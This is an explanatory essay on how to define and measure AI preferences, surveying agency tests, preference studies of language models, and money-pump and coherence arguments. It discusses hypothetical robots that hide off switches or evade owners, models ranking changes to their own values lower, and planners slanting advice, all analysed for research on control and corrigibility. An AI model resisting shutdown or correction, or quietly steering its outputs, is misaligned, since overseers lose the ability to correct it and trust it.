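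2. Given the policy, it takes only a few lines to write a planner that ignores rewards and outputs that policy. It is just as easy to write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does, and pair it with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
4. A believable explanation has to include more. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A believable account of a person has to specify how large such biases are, and the policy alone doesn't determine which choices are biased.

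The first three steps are a proof that assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could rig a language so that the true explanation has a one-character name. The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational. Even if the fourth step is wrong, the mirror image is still a problem because it is only two minus signs longer than the original.

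We therefore need assumptions about the planner or the rewards that we cannot deduce from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but not always. This rules out the planner that picks the lowest reward. However, it treats errors as random, so we would mistake a repeated error for a preference and conclude that the robot likes spilling coffee on Mondays. Researchers can add particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. They can also start from noisy rationality and adjust the planner to fit the data. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they presumably share some normative assumptions already.

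Engineers have another source of evidence if they can look inside the robot. Suppose they find a table of numbers and a routine that picks the action with the lowest number. They will call the numbers costs rather than conclude that the robot is trying to fail. That name still assumes that the robot is competent, but this hardly matters, because engineers who understand the table and the routine can predict the effect of changing either.

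Observers who see only a robot's behaviour could be badly surprised. A robot that stops when asked may value stopping and plan well, or it may value continuing to run but always choose the action that serves that value worst. The two robots behave identically until someone installs a better planner without changing the rewards. The robot that values running then begins to evade its owner.

### Two formal tests for goals

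In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for goals by changing a system's environment and observing how it responds. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

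Now the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that is after cheese switches to the left, but one that simply turns right keeps turning right, so it isn't an agent on this definition. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent either, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

This kind of experiment can separate what an agent pursues from what it only causes. The robot that cares only about coffee takes route A, and breaks the vase one time in five. It still takes route A if we put the vase away, but switches to route B if we lock a door on route A. So it is pursuing the coffee, and the broken vase is a side effect. We could use the same method on a robot that hides its off switch, by disconnecting the switch and making sure the robot knows. If it was hiding the switch to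 stay on, it would no longer have a reason to do so, whereas if it was pushing the switch aside because it was in the way, it would still have a reason to move it.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained policy with frozen parameters generally doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, but the training process would have produced a different policy for those effects. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy.

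MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system if we suppose that it is pursuing a particular utility function:

1. Choose a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This covers competent and incompetent pursuers of the goal without assuming anything else about them.
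3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts what the system does. The measure of accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniformly random guess.

In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is on the left or right with equal probability, the mouse can see it, and there is no ice. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its accuracy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A random guess has an accuracy of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the difference is 0.19. The same calculation works for other mice:

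| Mouse | How often it gets the cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always turns right | 50% | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

The last row shows the mirror-image problem again. A mouse that always avoids cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, so the score shows that cheese matters to the mouse but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that they could give such a mouse a negative score, but that would mean assuming that it is competent.

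They also tried the measure in a small simulated grid with a cliff, where the agent has to reach a target square. Scores fell as they made the agent's moves more random. When the candidate goal was the original reward function, scores also fell as they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

The score depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses. If the variables are a policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that every policy maximises some utility function over histories. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A system may also score low because nobody thought to test for its actual goal. The score describes behaviour only in the situations where researchers measured it, so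 a system may score quite differently in others.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers now try to measure preferences mainly in language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which state it would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

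They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent choices. Each outcome has a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number, and the chance that a model picks x over y depends on how far the two curves overlap. For instance, if the average for x is one unit higher and both curves have a variance of 1, the model picks x about 76% of the time. If such curves predict a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent in the sense that one ranking explains most of those choices.

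Larger models looked more coherent. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle, violating transitivity, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also implied some disturbing exchange rates. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

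The forced choice allows only "A" or "B", so a model cannot report a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but a model with many gaps could still answer decisively because it must pick one option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that adds two more answers, one for equal preference and one for "Depends / Cannot Decide".

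When models have no clear favourite, they often pick the same letter even when the options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, and found that averaging over both orders made the utility functions fit much better. But the average would also be near 50–50 if the model had a gap in its preferences, or a habit of picking the first option. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports this ambiguity for Anthropic's Claude Opus, whose near-even choices on questions of taste could reflect either indifference or a habit of picking the same position.

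Improving one of the options tests whether a model has more than a rough ranking. If it prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions, from worst to best, of each of 100 outcomes, nearly all from the list Mazeika and colleagues used. They had models compare every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and checked whether the models ever chose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the comparisons were free of such reversals. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the reversals, because the models picked the better version 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly.

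The 59.5% is hard to interpret on its own. One choice out of 20 in the wrong direction is enough to fail a comparison across all seven versions, and most of the curves did rise overall. But a model also passes if its choices don't change at all between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on scored highest, at 80.1%, and its choices changed notably little from the worst version to the best.

Ajayi and colleagues also found no clear improvement with size. The small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% with reasoning switched off, and 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% with it on. Reasoning also helped most of the other models, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. The lack of a clear size trend casts doubt on the claim that coherence grows consistently with scale, at least for comparisons this fine.

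Wording makes a large difference in some experiments. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that the prompt can activate or suppress a preference between names, cities or numbers. When asked which one it would "put first", the model mostly picks the one that comes first in the alphabet or on the number line, which is a sensible answer if the question is about order rather than preference. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that changing the prompt has effects of 69 to 100 percentage points in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and argues that no wording gives privileged access to what a model is disposed to endorse.

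Mazeika and colleagues had checked for this problem. They varied the language, spelling, phrasing and labels of their questions, and the utilities from different versions correlated strongly in the two models they report. Both results can hold because a list that runs from getting a parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness can keep roughly the same order while many close comparisons change.

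Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* when they varied the task around the question. They gave five models choices to make, both as standalone questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order between categories survived, but the order within categories changed considerably. Exchange rates moved by a median factor of 2.47. These rates are sensitive to shifts in utility because Mazeika and colleagues calculate them from curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of a quantity. If utility is the natural logarithm of the number of lives, a shift of 0.9 in utility multiplies the exchange rate by about 2.5.

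In a separate experiment, the models ranked 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes". Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned more towards poorer countries in video scripts and more towards richer ones when there was no surrounding task. A model writing a script may be choosing what it thinks the speaker would say, in which case its own preferences, if it has any, needn't have changed. We could also describe each model as having one fixed preference that takes the task into account. But that description helps us predict its choices in a new kind of task only if we know how the task affects them.

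### From answers to actions

In all these experiments, models choose between descriptions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which they show in what they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes an attempt to measure revealed preferences by making 20 models perform the tasks they choose. The models had similar preferences, which suggests that their choices weren't just noise.

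If a preference causes behaviour, it should affect more than a model's answers to questions about what it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the utility measurement with seven models. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that if their work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model ranked highly and sometimes one it ranked low.

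Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. Consequences also mattered. When winning would fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no such consequence.

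This is good evidence that a coherent ranking of answers need not motivate a model, but it doesn't show that the models have no motives. Most of the outcomes involved saving lives and differed in whose lives or how many, so a model could reasonably do its best in either case. It also may not have believed in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier finding by Slama and colleagues that measured preferences predicted models' donation advice and which requests they refused.

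### Control when preferences can change

If a preference is only a pattern of choice, we learn about just the choices we measure. Someone who has watched the robot choose between drinks still doesn't know whether it will hide its off switch. One result from Mazeika and colleagues looks more directly relevant. They described futures in which a model's own preference between two outcomes had flipped, and found that larger models ranked flips of strong preferences lower. They call this a decline in corrigibility, but add that it does not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values. A model can rank a described future low without trying to prevent it, and only experiments on behaviour, such as how it responds to shutdown, can test whether it would try.

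If a preference is an internal state, people might be able to find and change it before the system acts. Mazeika and colleagues predicted models' utilities from their internal activity, more accurately in larger models. The activity therefore contains information about the utilities, but to show that a model uses this information to choose, researchers would need to alter the internal state and see whether the choices change accordingly. Mazeika and colleagues instead attempted control by training a small model to give the same answers as a simulated assembly of citizens, and they report that this reduced its political bias. Given Zhou and Ackerman's result, we should check whether such training changes anything besides the answers.

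Dennett's approach is the most useful for predicting resistance, because it can cover situations that nobody has observed. But the prediction depends on whether the system in question is the trained robot or the process that trains it. If the owner fits a kind of off switch that the robot has never encountered, a robot with a frozen policy may ignore it. If the manufacturer then retrains the robot in a house with the new switch and rewards only deliveries, the robot may learn to avoid the switch. In that case the training process did the adapting, and the manufacturer can stop that process or change what it rewards.

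None of the three definitions implies that preferences stay fixed. Suppose the robot fetches coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday. Either its preferences changed overnight, or it has always preferred coffee on Mondays and tea on Tuesdays. Its choices are the same in both cases. If preferences are internal states, we can settle the question by checking whether the stored values changed. On Dennett's approach, we should use whichever description better predicts what the robot does on Wednesday.

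The difference matters for control because it determines whether the robot has a reason to prevent the switch to tea. If on Monday it cares only about how much coffee it delivers in the long run, it has a reason, because becoming a tea robot would mean delivering less coffee. If it always preferred tea on Tuesdays, its preferences aren't changing, so there is nothing to prevent. If it cares only about today's coffee, it has no reason to care what it prefers tomorrow.

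The preference-and-outcome model needs only the preferences that an agent has when it chooses, so an observer may treat them as fixed for a single decision. But an agent with a months-long plan to avoid shutdown has to keep pursuing it through many decisions, perhaps across many tasks, and in some systems its goals are stored as text that people can edit. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the writing task was enough to alter some of the preferences they measured. Predicting a months-long plan therefore requires evidence that the particular preference behind it lasts for months, and a utility function fitted to one set of answers can't provide that evidence.

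## Must a capable agent fit the model?

If every sufficiently capable agent had to behave like an expected-utility maximiser, we could predict a good deal about future AI systems without measuring their preferences at all. Writers on AI safety have argued for something like this since Omohundro's early papers. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the argument step by step:

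1. If an agent's preferences break any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a certain loss.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not accept such a series of trades.
3. So their preferences will meet all four conditions, and they will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Bales is discussing systems that roughly match people at creative, scientific, economic, political and military thinking. He says the conclusion is worth having only if it helps us predict what those systems will do. He thinks it wouldn't help much, and that both premises are false.

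The argument's conclusion is stronger than the preference-and-outcome model, which allows preferential gaps. If the argument worked, it would show that capable agents have no such gaps and weigh every risk by its probability.

### Trading in circles

Omohundro's traveller, who preferred each of three cities to the next in a circle, wasted only time and energy. A trader can profit from such preferences through a series of trades that philosophers call a money pump.

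Suppose the owner gives the coffee robot £100 and lets it buy its own beans. The robot prefers Brazilian beans to Colombian, Colombian to Ethiopian, and Ethiopian to Brazilian, and it will pay £1 to swap a bag for one it prefers. It starts with a bag of Brazilian beans.

| Trader's offer | Why the robot accepts | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian for Brazilian, for £1 | It prefers Ethiopian to Brazilian | £99 |
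| Colombian for Ethiopian, for £1 | It prefers Colombian to Ethiopian | £98 |
| Brazilian for Colombian, for £1 | It prefers Brazilian to Colombian | £97 |

The robot has its original beans back and is £3 poorer. After 33 rounds it has the same beans and £1.

This robot treats every trade as if it were the last. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that an agent could look at the whole sequence before it starts. That would save the robot here, but a cleverer trader can exploit a robot that looks ahead. Suppose the trader announces three offers in advance, and the trading ends when the robot accepts one. The robot can first pay £1 to keep its Brazilian beans. If it declines, it can swap them for Colombian beans for free, and if it declines again, for Ethiopian beans, also for free. If it declines all three offers, it keeps its beans and all its money.

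The robot works backwards. If it got as far as the Ethiopian beans, it would take them, because it prefers them to Brazilian. Declining the Colombian beans would therefore leave it with Ethiopian, and it prefers Colombian, so it would take the Colombian beans if it got that far. This means that declining to pay at the start would leave it with Colombian. It would rather have Brazilian beans and £1 less, so it pays £1 for Brazilian beans it could have had free.

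In this pump, every choice the agent would make by reasoning backward ends the trading. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* explains that this is an advantage because the older pump with foresight oddly required the agent to trust its future rationality even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally.

The robot could still keep its pound by deciding at the start to decline every offer and sticking to that plan when it is offered the Ethiopian beans. But it would then have to turn down beans it prefers. Cyclic preferences do seem to be a handicap, at least for an agent that meets traders like this one.

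### What the theorems prove

Defenders of the first premise often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or lose out by its own standards. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the results given this name and found that none of them proves this.

Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's involves losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. For example, an agent that gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 will pay 60p each for two tickets, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. It spends £1.20 and gets back £1. Fixing its probabilities would prevent this loss without changing its preferences.

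The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a capable agent must fit the model. It shows that unless a policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, another policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the general claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which overlooks completeness.

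The first premise therefore depends on money pumps, and these depend on assumptions about how agents choose. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that compelling money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, and that something close to one supports continuity. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions all assume complete preferences, so the case for all four depends on the argument for completeness.

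### The egg and the album

Thornley's example of a preferential gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). The agent prefers the egg with an extra dollar (A+) to the egg alone, but it has no preference between the album and either of them, because a dollar is too little to make it prefer the egg to the album.

The agent starts with A+, an egg and a dollar. A trader offers B for A+, and the agent accepts, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A, the egg alone, for B, and the agent accepts again. It now has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both.

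The robot with cyclic preferences could escape its loss only by acting against a preference, whereas this agent could have declined either trade without doing so. Philosophers call the album case a non-forcing money pump, because the agent's preferences permit the loss but don't require it.

Thornley proposes a rule that removes even the possibility of loss, under which the agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, the agent would decline A because it ranks A below A+. It would keep B, the album, which is no worse by its own standards than the A+ it started with.

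He also proves that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a later choice between Y and Z.

1. Because it looks ahead, it goes on only if it doesn't rank both Y and Z below X.
2. Suppose it ranks Y below X, so that the rule forbids Y and leaves only Z.
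3. Choosing Z would go against its preferences only if it ranked Z below Y.
4. But then it would rank Z below Y and Y below X, and so Z below X. Both options would be worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming might end up with only bad options. Thornley would blame that on its ignorance, since an agent with complete preferences can be unlucky in the same way.

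### Replies to the rule

One reply is that an agent with no preference between B and A has no reason to refuse to swap them. That is true of an agent that accepts every trade it doesn't dislike. An agent that declines every trade it doesn't positively want makes the opposite mistake, because if it starts with the plain egg, it will refuse the album even when the trader would then offer the egg and a dollar for it. Thornley's agent avoids both mistakes because it considers the whole sequence of trades and remembers what it has turned down.

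The appeal to memory is controversial. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson seems to leave memory out. If a rational choice depends only on what an agent can still get, then A+ stops mattering once it is gone, and nothing counts against taking A. That may be right about rationality, but the argument about AI is a prediction about how machines will behave, and a machine can easily keep a list of the offers it has declined.

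Gustafsson also tries to construct a money pump that forces a loss on agents with incomplete preferences. It relies on a principle of precaution, roughly that an agent should avoid a later choice that might leave it worse off and can't leave it better off. An agent that accepts the principle will pay to avoid facing such a choice. The obvious objection is that the later choice is up to the agent, so if it knows it will decline the bad trade, it has nothing to take precautions against.

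Several philosophers had already defended incomplete preferences for reasons unrelated to AI. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, uses a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still handle a series of choices rationally. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor full transitivity, only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict one.

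In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen adapts Richard Bradley's work to sequences of choices. He was answering John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences will follow plans that are worse by their own standards. Under Petersen's rule, an agent considers the plans that its preferences permit now, and rules out any that were worse than another of these plans at an earlier point in the sequence. He proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof also covers uncertain situations, though an agent that simply replans at every step needs the extra condition that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

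This leaves a subtler worry, which Petersen calls trammelling. An agent that keeps refusing options because of its past choices might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. His answer uses a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it is carrying out one of two permissible plans and need not prefer hay. For agents that meet choices they hadn't considered, he proves that some gaps in their preferences remain however many choices they face.

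A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan at once and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen and his critic seem to agree about what the mule does, but differ over which part of its behaviour matters. If the mule is already halfway to the hay, we can predict the rest of its walk by assuming it prefers hay. The same assumption would give wrong predictions about what twenty mules with the same preferences will do tomorrow, because some of them will go to the water. Thornley's design for a shutdown button relies on gaps of this kind in an agent's preferences, so it matters for that design whether we describe the preferences as complete.

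Bales wants a model of how AI systems behave, while Thornley asks whether they will actually decide by maximising expected utility. This difference may also explain why Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purpose, despite Thornley's objection. Bales leaves that dispute open and challenges the first premise by questioning a condition other than completeness.

### Risks that no money can cover

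That condition is continuity. Suppose the robot prefers coffee to no coffee, and no coffee to a fire, but would rather go without coffee than accept any chance of a fire, however small. Its preferences then violate continuity. A trader can charge it a penny to remove a chance of fire, whether that chance is one in ten or one in a billion.

Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The robot pays a fixed price for a benefit as small as the trader likes, but it does get the benefit, so its loss isn't certain. He finds no argument that capable systems must avoid such trades. A system that gives infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would accept them, and might be right to by its own standards. We could still assume continuity to keep the mathematics simple, but an agent doesn't have to satisfy it to avoid exploitation.

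Continuity is relevant to control because people might want a robot to follow absolute rules. "Never accept any chance of disabling the off switch" violates continuity just as the fire rule does, and money pumps give us no reason to expect a capable agent to abandon it. It is still a poor rule, because almost anything the robot does has some minute chance of damaging the switch. A robot that took the rule literally would spend all its time protecting the switch and never make coffee.

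### Is it worth avoiding every money pump?

The second premise is that capable systems won't be exploitable. The argument for it is that engineers, markets and eventually AI systems themselves will keep improving these systems, and an exploitable system is presumably less competent than it could be. Bales agrees that this makes systems less exploitable, but doubts that it will eliminate exploitable behaviour entirely.

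Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce inconsistent preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Few boards seem to go bankrupt because of such cycles. Either nobody exploits them, or voting has advantages that make up for the losses.

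To exploit an agent's circular preferences, someone would need to know about them, want to use them, and have something to trade. The coffee robot loses nothing if no trader deals in those three kinds of beans. An agent with flawless preferences can still lose its money to someone who lies to it, threatens it or knows more about the stock market. The effort spent on perfecting its preferences could instead have gone into teaching it about finance.

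Perfect consistency may also require more computation than an agent can perform. An agent that represents the world in fine detail can't work out the expected utility of every option, or even reliably act as if it had. It can simplify its picture of the world or use an approximation. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the conditions than humans do, perhaps because their preferences are simpler.

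The most interesting drawback he describes arises when an AI system designs its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make its successor consistent, it has to change at least one of these preferences, perhaps by having the successor prefer A to C. The successor will give up resources to replace C with A, which its designer considers a change for the worse. An inconsistent agent can therefore have a reason, based on its own preferences, not to build a consistent one. This is a difficulty for Omohundro's claim that self-improving machines will make their preferences consistent.

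Bales judges that these drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits, but both are hard to measure. He acknowledges that AI systems might exploit each other in ways that people can't, for instance by reading each other's source code. A system that traded all day with others like itself would have much more to gain from consistency than a company board.

Bales instead suggests that the pressure will make advanced systems more like expected-utility maximisers than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often face and where exploitation is a serious risk. Even this tells us little about what they will do because, as Shah argued, any behaviour fits some utility function. We would need to know something about their particular utility functions, either from how engineers train the systems or from a general argument, such as one that successful agents favour simple goals. Bales thinks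 expected utility theory will be one of several useful models, alongside game theory and more informal ideas about goals.

### Pressure without proof

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended a claim much like Bales's weaker one. She accepts Shah's result but thinks it misses the point, because coherence arguments are informative if they make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, even if they rule none out.

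Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, for morning classes that he can't attend. If the assistant wants a good membership and more money, but weighs these differently from one choice to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, although an outside observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence. If it can notice the waste and change itself, it has a reason to do so.

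Pressure to be consistent can also come from the assistant's makers, who might fix the problem, or from users, who might switch to a more consistent competitor. Grace expects that systems under this pressure will usually end up wanting roughly what they wanted before, with fewer conflicts. They would then be more effective, like a company that stopped rotating between three chief executives with different plans. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years of it haven't made humans consistent.

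This is a much better argument than the one from theorems, because it includes facts about agents that the theorems leave out. But it requires an agent that already has something like goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) states this condition in its summary, which predicts some pressure towards coherence "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". A table of stored chess moves has no standards of its own by which it could be wasting anything. Its makers do have standards, but they could respond to poor play by enlarging the table, without giving it goals.

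Even an agent with goals might have an easier response to a money pump than revising its preferences. After losing £3, the coffee robot could refuse to deal with that trader again. It would still have cyclic preferences, but would be safe until another trader came along.

The dispute about completeness also affects one of Grace's examples. She imagines a creature that doesn't mind whether it trades anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, and expects it to settle on a single exchange rate of about twelve. But this range is a preferential gap, and the creature could keep it and follow Thornley's rule. The gym assistant is under clearer pressure to fit the model, because it loses money.

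The experiments on language models by Mazeika and colleagues and by Ajayi and colleagues are a weak test of this pressure, because the models only answer questions and lose nothing by answering inconsistently. A better test would give a system a task in which inconsistent choices use up resources it needs, and then check whether further training removes the inconsistency.

Even if the pressure is strong, we can't infer from it whether people will keep control. A robot might stop about half the times its owner asks, because it cares about both coffee and obedience and weighs them erratically. It could become more consistent by always stopping or by never stopping. On Grace's account, the result depends on what the robot mostly wanted to begin with and on who revises it. If its owner does, she will presumably make it always stop.

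### Agents that come apart

The model treats an agent as a single thing. Owen Cotton-Barratt separates agency into goals, an understanding of the situation, the capacity to plan, and the means to act, which need not all belong to the same system. People combine all four, but institutions often divide them up. A company has a legal goal, to make money for its shareholders, and a board of directors that does the planning. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals, which come from the patient's wishes.

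Software can separate planning from preferences. Google Maps plans journeys but has no preference about whether anyone arrives. We could build a coffee-fetching robot the same way, with the goal stored in the owner's settings, cameras that report where things are, a remote program that suggests routes for any goal it receives, and wheels that follow the route.

The assembled robot might fit the model perfectly even though no single part fits it well, so separating the parts doesn't by itself make an agent safe. But it does change what people would need to control. The owner sets the objective by editing the settings, and she can override the robot by cutting the connection between the planner and the wheels. Her main worry is that training may have given the planner goals of its own, which it could pursue by slanting the routes it suggests, and she may not notice. She needs to check both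 the plans and the software that passes information between the parts, since a fault in that software could send the planner the wrong goal.

In principle, planning for an outcome doesn't require wanting it. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it. Whether engineers can build a powerful general planner that has no goals of its own is an open question, and Cotton-Barratt doesn't claim that they can. Parts that develop together may also work better than parts that engineers develop separately and then combine, so competition could favour agents whose parts are harder to separate.

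### Agents that steer

Richard Ngo doubts that utility functions describe the goals of intelligent agents well, even when all of an agent's parts are in one place. In *On Goal-Models*, published in February 2026, he proposes that an agent has a model of how it wants the world to be, much as it has a model of how the world is. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they score every possible world, usually by simple features such as how much people consume. He calls goal-models "local but deep". An architect may have a detailed idea of the cathedral she wants, including how its parts fit together, but she may be unable to say how far another cathedral falls short of it, or how she would trade a chance of getting one cathedral against a chance of getting another.

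Such an agent compares the current state of its work with the ideal and corrects the difference, rather than choosing between lotteries. A guided rocket, for example, keeps adjusting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss on the left or the right. Ngo thinks this works best when an agent is already close to its goal. A schoolchild who wants to run a large company first has to choose between plans, which is closer to what the standard theory describes. But he suspects that people make even these choices by steering toward an ideal, picking the plans that fit their idea of who they are, such as "I'm a good person", and avoiding evidence against it.

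If an AI system worked like this, setting its objective would mean shaping a detailed ideal, and perhaps also the system's idea of itself. Adding a penalty for broken vases would make little sense, because there would be no total to subtract it from. The owner would have to make an unbroken vase part of the robot's picture of a successful morning. She would also want to know what the robot does when its surroundings no longer resemble that picture, since the picture guides it only when the two are similar. Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate", and we can't yet use it to find or measure a goal-model inside a system.

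A reader of *On Goal-Models* offered a more concrete example, the decision transformer, which is a program that learns to predict recorded behaviour. To make it act, engineers tell it that the episode ends in success and have it predict what the agent does next. It has no utility function, and it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to succeed.

Suppose a program learns to deliver coffee by imitating the successful trips in a set of records. In those records, robots took route A on 90% of trips and delivered the coffee on 60% of those. They took route B on the other 10% and delivered on 90% of those. Successful trips on A therefore make up 54% of all trips and successful trips on B make up 9%, so about 86% of successful trips (54 out of 63) used A. The program will take A about 86% of the time, whereas an expected-utility maximiser whose goal was to deliver the coffee would always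 take B.

The owner needs to change the records to change what this program does. If the recorded robots usually stopped when someone asked, even on mornings when they went on to succeed, the program will probably stop too, out of something like habit. Anyone who predicted its behavior from what it stood to gain by continuing would be wrong. The habit could fail in a house unlike any in the records.

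### Goals in plain language

Language agents depart from the standard picture in another way. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini use the term "language agents" for systems that store their goals, beliefs and plans as text and repeatedly call a language model to do different parts of a job. One call might turn the goal "bring the owner coffee at nine" into a plan, and another might revise the plan after the agent notes that the kitchen door is locked.

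Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, whose goals are written as text, make losing control less likely because developers can write the goal down instead of hoping that a reward signal will instil it, and people can read what the agent is trying to do. In one respect these agents fit the preference-and-outcome model unusually well, because we can predict them by asking what someone with those goals and beliefs would do. But the text isn't a full utility function. "Bring coffee at nine and don't disturb the baby" doesn't specify how to weigh a late coffee against a crying baby, so the language model has to settle that trade-off each time.

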